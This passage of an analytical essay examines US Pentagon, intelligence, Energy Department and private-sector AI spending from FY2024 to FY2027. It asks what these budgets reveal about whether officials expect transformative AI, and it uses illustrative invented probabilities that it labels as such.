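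If the Pentagon did give up jets for drones, that would be strong evidence that officials value cheap autonomous weapons, but little evidence about whether they expect AGI. Military Times describes an Army plan to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or around $2,900 each. Drones at that price can be worth buying even with only simple software, because they are numerous and expendable.

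Michael made the same argument for many cheap weapons over a few expensive ones when discussing hypersonic missiles, which have nothing to do with AGI. At the May hearing he praised a company developing missiles that would cost less than $500,000 each, compared with $50 million for existing ones. The war with Iran had given officials new reasons for this preference.

An offer to cut weapons to keep the AI computing program would be similar evidence that Michael expected AGI soon, but he doesn't seem to have made one. According to Breaking Defense, he said that without reconciliation the department "won't be able to buy as much", which apparently applied to the AI Arsenal too. He was willing to cut other weapons to protect drones, but seemed to accept a slower start for the data centers. If he had expected AGI within two or three years, it would have made more sense to put the data centers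 ahead of drones, unless he was relying on companies' data centers in the meantime.

### Why words and money can differ

Officials who make strong claims and request little money may be sincere. Some are short of money, as Austin said he was under the FY2025 cap. Others expect someone else to pay. When asked on 16 September 2026 whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies, Michael replied, "I hope not" (BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). Someone with that view could expect enormous progress and see no reason for taxpayers to finance it.

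Officials can also act through rules and contracts. Michael told senators that the directive governing autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Changing it could affect the military's reliance on AI more than another billion dollars would. In October, Hegseth asked his audience which rules he could remove with his signature. Michael, by then a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, threatened AI companies with export controls if they did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*.

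The break with Anthropic is the most expensive of these actions, although it has no budget line. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Claims Journal reports. A judge in California had ruled for Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington had not yet decided. The White House did not fully share the Pentagon's position. In May its chief of staff reportedly overruled the supply-chain label for the National Security Agency's contract, according to The Cipher Brief. The government therefore had no single view of AI that could be inferred, even from an action this expensive.

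The opposite mismatch, a large request justified in ordinary terms, also has innocent explanations. Congressional appropriators are more likely to fund a data center that replaces scattered clusters of chips than one meant for an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so officials have a reason to give the most ordinary justification that is true. They may also want to hide their expectations from China.

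By late 2026, officials also had a political reason not to forecast transformative AI. Trump had called some warnings about AI a "hoax", and Michael complained that talk of doom led to "fear of data centers". An official who privately expected AI to transform society would have had little to gain from saying so in a request for $46 billion worth of data centers. The lack of a forecast in the FY2027 request is therefore weaker evidence that officials didn't expect transformative AI than the lack of one in the FY2025 request. In the earlier case, the White House was preparing to call AI era-defining, and Pentagon officials risked little by agreeing.

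## Allowing for what the public defense request leaves out

For FY2025 the administration requested about $102 billion for intelligence, 56 times the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI total, and published only two figures for it. Other spending that matters for transformative AI is public but is done by the Energy Department or companies. Some preparations cost too little to appear in any budget. Each of these gaps weakens, to a different degree, what the defense request can show about expectations of transformative AI.

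### What the intelligence totals can rule out

The National Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that serves policymakers. It funds all of the CIA and the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. According to CRS, the law requires the administration to publish only the total it requests for the national program, but the Pentagon also publishes its totals for the military program.

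The amounts below are in billions of dollars. Those up to FY2025 come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| Fiscal year | National, requested | National, granted | Military, requested | Military, granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| FY2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| FY2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
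| FY2027 | 81.9 | Not settled | 50.0 | Not settled |

The military program and most of the national one are already inside the defense budget, so adding them to the Pentagon's request would count the money twice.

These totals set only a very loose limit on hidden AI spending. Two percent of the FY2025 intelligence request would have paid for a second AI program larger than the public one. Congress cut more than that from each program's FY2026 request, giving the national program $3.8 billion less than requested, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and the military program $2.7 billion less, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

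In each of the first three years, the two requests together were too small to fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would cost $122 billion a year. They also had to cover satellites, spies and analysts.

Changes from year to year are more useful than the totals. The combined request fell by $0.1 billion between FY2024 and FY2025, so a new secret AI program costing $10 billion would have meant cutting about a tenth of everything else. Later requests left more room for one, as the combined request grew by $13.9 billion for FY2026 and the military request grew by another $16.4 billion for FY2027, to $50.0 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* explains that total only as "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War". For the national program, ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the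 National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out nearly all further disclosure. The military increase is big enough to include a large AI purchase, but it could also be for something else, such as new satellites.

Secret money also exists outside both programs. For example, the military program omits some drones whose main purpose isn't intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the Senate's FY2027 defense bill has a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" in the budget for launching military satellites. That adjustment is larger than the Pentagon's whole AI request for FY2025. It may well pay for rockets, but we can't tell from the label. Unlike most secret programs, the $2.4 billion "AI-Enabled Deterrence" item has AI in its title.

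Some AI spending could also be in the information technology budget. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for technology and cyberspace activities in FY2024, including both classified and unclassified systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants $58.5B in 2024 for IT and cyber activities*. The Department of Defense lists the classified part as a separate total in its overview of that request. If that part were a fifth of the request, a share chosen only for illustration, it would be $11.7 billion, more than six times the AI total. But nearly all of it could be for things other than AI, such as payroll systems and encrypted radios.

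The Pentagon's cyber request may include AI programs that don't have "cyber" in their names, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. The Pentagon normally sends Congress the details of classified programs in an annex. The cyber request grew by $1.0 billion between FY2024 and FY2025. If all of that growth had been for AI outside the published AI total, requested spending on AI would have risen by more than half in the year when the published AI request appeared flat.

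### Chips for the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for about $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. The report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), relies on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman refused to discuss the shortage of chips and complained about leaks.

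Part of the money would prepare data centers for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs liquid cooling and a lot of power. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing sooner. The Pentagon's four company agreements have the same combined ceiling, which appears to be a coincidence.

The agencies needed the chips because they had fallen behind. The CIA, the NSA and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks because those versions required the superchip. The agencies had not budgeted enough for suitable facilities in earlier years, and the new models used more computing than many experts had expected a year or two before.

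This shortage is the best public clue to what the secret budgets for FY2024 to FY2026 contained. If officials had hidden a large program for transformative AI in those budgets, the government would probably have had modern chips by May 2026, and the CIA could have run a commercial chatbot on its own network. Officials could have reserved chips for a very secret program, but they would have been withholding them while the White House was looking for $9 billion to help the agencies that lacked them.

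In the earlier worked example, a flat public budget lowered the probability of public preparation from 6.7 percent to 1 percent. Suppose that officials who were preparing had a one-in-three chance of putting the whole program in secret accounts, in which case the public budget would certainly look flat. The probability would then fall only to about 4 percent. If the chip shortage was also a fifth as likely with a secret program as without one, the probability would fall further, to a little over 1 percent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that secrecy is a smaller problem for the three earlier requests than the size of the intelligence budget suggests.

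Secrecy is a bigger problem for FY2027 because the $9 billion plan is a large computing purchase that officials did not intend the public to see. It is five times the Pentagon's FY2025 AI total and about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But the officials described a need to run companies' models for tasks such as finding overlooked intercepts. That purpose is closer to the military-technology hypothesis than to public preparation.

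The plan is also weak evidence about the Pentagon in particular. The national program has its own planning process under the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House approved the request. The plan may reflect the expectations spy agencies have for AI more than those of the Army or Navy.

Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. By early December 2026 it had not passed a regular defense bill for FY2027, and no one had publicly confirmed that it had provided the money another way. Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts* does not mention chips for intelligence agencies in its summary of the exemptions the White House requested.

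Outsiders may never see the detailed amounts Congress decides on. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts them in a classified annex that would have the legal force of public law. ExecutiveGov reports that the House committee approved its own bill with more investment in AI. Neither authorization bill would provide the money.

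Adding the $9 billion to the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for computing could count some money twice, because part of the $46 billion would build data centers that meet the standard for the most sensitive intelligence. The chips could also account for more than half of the increase in the military intelligence request. If the money instead came from the national program's flat $81.9 billion, it took 11 percent of that program away from other uses, which would be a substantial sacrifice.

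The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later gave a vaguer total, reporting in August that the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA had already spent "billions" on AI, including on weapons that need less human control and on tests of military networks. The public requests for FY2024 and FY2025 alone add up to $3.6 billion, so "billions" does not imply a hidden program.

### The Energy Department

The Energy Department is responsible for nuclear weapons, energy and basic science, and it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so it serves defense directly even though the Pentagon doesn't pay for it. Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois mostly serve open research in fields such as materials and medicine. The contracts for the three machines totaled roughly $1.7 billion over several years,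 close to the Pentagon's AI request for a single year. The department bought them mainly for scientific simulation, but all three can also train AI models.

The newer programs are aimed more clearly at AI. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a separate partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne in Illinois. The next month President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the department to build a shared AI platform for science and security. In these partnerships, companies supply some of the capital and share the computing, so even the Energy Department's budget understates how much computing the government can use.

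In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, nearly three times the Pentagon's AI total for FY2025 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same day, the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would decline in 2027, so AI was getting a larger share of a shrinking budget. The pledge is for science, and counting it as defense spending would repeat the mistake that inflated the autonomy total. The clearest recent defense item outside the Pentagon is the $115 million for AI in nuclear security in the 2025 reconciliation law.

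A president who wanted a national AI project might well give it to the Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The lack of a large training center in the Pentagon's requests is therefore weaker evidence about the whole government than about the Pentagon. But the Energy Department's entire FY2024 request was about $52 billion, less than half of the $122 billion benchmark, so it could not have funded a project that size from its own budget.

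### What companies already pay for

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The Pentagon's figures are far smaller. Some of the companies' spending is for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI data centers are the main reason it is growing.

| Pentagon request | Amount | Companies' 2026 plan as a multiple |
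|---|---|---|
| AI, FY2024 or FY2025 | $1.8 billion | About 400 |
| Autonomy, FY2026 | $13.4 billion | 54 |
| AI computing, FY2027 | $46.0 billion | 16 |

The four companies together planned to invest almost as much as the Pentagon requested for all its weapons. In the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, Hurst said the record FY2027 budget request included more than $750 billion to develop and buy weapons.

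An official who expects transformative AI may conclude from this that more public money would hardly matter. Suppose that doubling total investment would bring transformative AI forward by two years, an invented figure. Adding $1.8 billion to $725 billion would then bring it forward by less than three days, and adding $46 billion by about two months. The same money would make a much larger difference in a neglected part of the defense budget. On this view, a well-informed official who expects transformative AI would submit a small AI request.

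The government can also use what the companies build. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, and that federal customers could use the latest ones in August through a service with government security approval. Agencies had been getting such models almost free.

This argument relies partly on hindsight. Officials prepared the FY2025 request in 2023, when the same four companies invested about $150 billion. That was already more than eighty times the Pentagon's AI total, so the argument still applied, but few people then knew that the companies would multiply their spending almost fivefold in three years. It is hard to believe that officials held back on the FY2024 request because they foresaw the boom, since the components planned that request before ChatGPT existed.

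The argument also applies only to what companies have a reason to buy. Even with private investment on this scale, the CIA did not have a computer that could run the newest ChatGPT on secret files. Companies can't quickly convert commercial data centers for classified work, because classified ones are physically separate and have stricter security. Officials who expected transformative AI and trusted companies to build it would still have needed classified data centers, and the money for them fell short.

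Secure facilities are an imperfect test, though, because companies will build them if they expect the government to rent them. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025, slightly more than the Pentagon's request for AI computing. The agencies run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's networks, so some of the public investment that seems to be missing may appear later as rent.

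Companies are less likely to pay for government evaluation or emergency planning. They test their own models, but can't do so against classified military networks without the government's help. Officials also have reason to want results from a tester with no product to sell. No company has a duty to plan what the armed forces would do if a rival stole a leading model's weights.

Spending on evaluators and planners is better evidence of whether officials expect transformative AI than total spending is. Private investment gives officials who expect it a good reason not to buy more chips, but no reason to go without evaluators. However, evaluators and planners cost little and may work elsewhere, so the public defense request may not show them.

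### Preparations that cost almost nothing

The defense budget leaves out some of the government's AI work run by other departments. For FY2024, Congress allowed the Commerce Department up to $10 million for a new AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models. In November 2024, the institute set up a task force on AI's risks to national security, with members from the Pentagon, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories.

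Legal powers can cost even less. In October 2023, before the FY2025 request was final, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order addressed two of the signs listed earlier, evaluation and the security of weights, without requiring money from the Pentagon. It fits the hypothesis that officials expected a great deal from AI and left companies to develop it, although officials could also have wanted the reports because they were unsure what to expect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

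His administration later moved toward its own testing. In May 2026, only hours before the ceremony, it canceled the signing of an order that would have set up a process for companies to share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov later reported that the NSA was in talks with leading developers under a White House directive on voluntary testing. An NSA official would not confirm whether any company had let the agency use an unreleased model. Meanwhile, the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos model against highly protected foreign networks, despite the Pentagon's break with the company. A former senior official told reporters that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". The public budget does not reflect this strong claim about AI in cyber operations.

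The Senate's intelligence bill includes several more preparations of this kind. It would start a three-year pilot for the NSA to share threat intelligence with frontier developers, which is almost exactly the help that the left-to-companies hypothesis predicts. It would also give outside researchers a place to test models before release, and pay for research on whether the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The committee reported the bill in August 2026, so it is evidence of senators' concerns that summer, not of what the Pentagon expected when it prepared the three earlier requests.

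The published AI total could not have shown preparations this small. If each person costs $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier for evaluators, a planning group of 20 would cost $6 million a year. Even eight such groups, at $48 million, could be hidden by rounding.

An inexpensive preparation can still be strong evidence if outsiders learn of it. Suppose officials who expect transformative AI have a 60 percent chance of having a detailed emergency plan for it, and other officials have a 10 percent chance. Finding such a plan would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the officials expect transformative AI from 20 percent to 60 percent. But if outsiders learn of only one such plan in ten, failing to find one lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent.

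A plan for AGI wouldn't by itself show that officials expect AGI, because armed forces plan for many things they don't expect. In 2011, as a training exercise, officers at US Strategic Command wrote a detailed plan for defending the country against zombies. A plan for AGI would be stronger evidence if officials had assigned permanent staff to it, rehearsed it with the companies and changed other plans to match. None of these steps would cost enough to noticeably change the total requested for AI.
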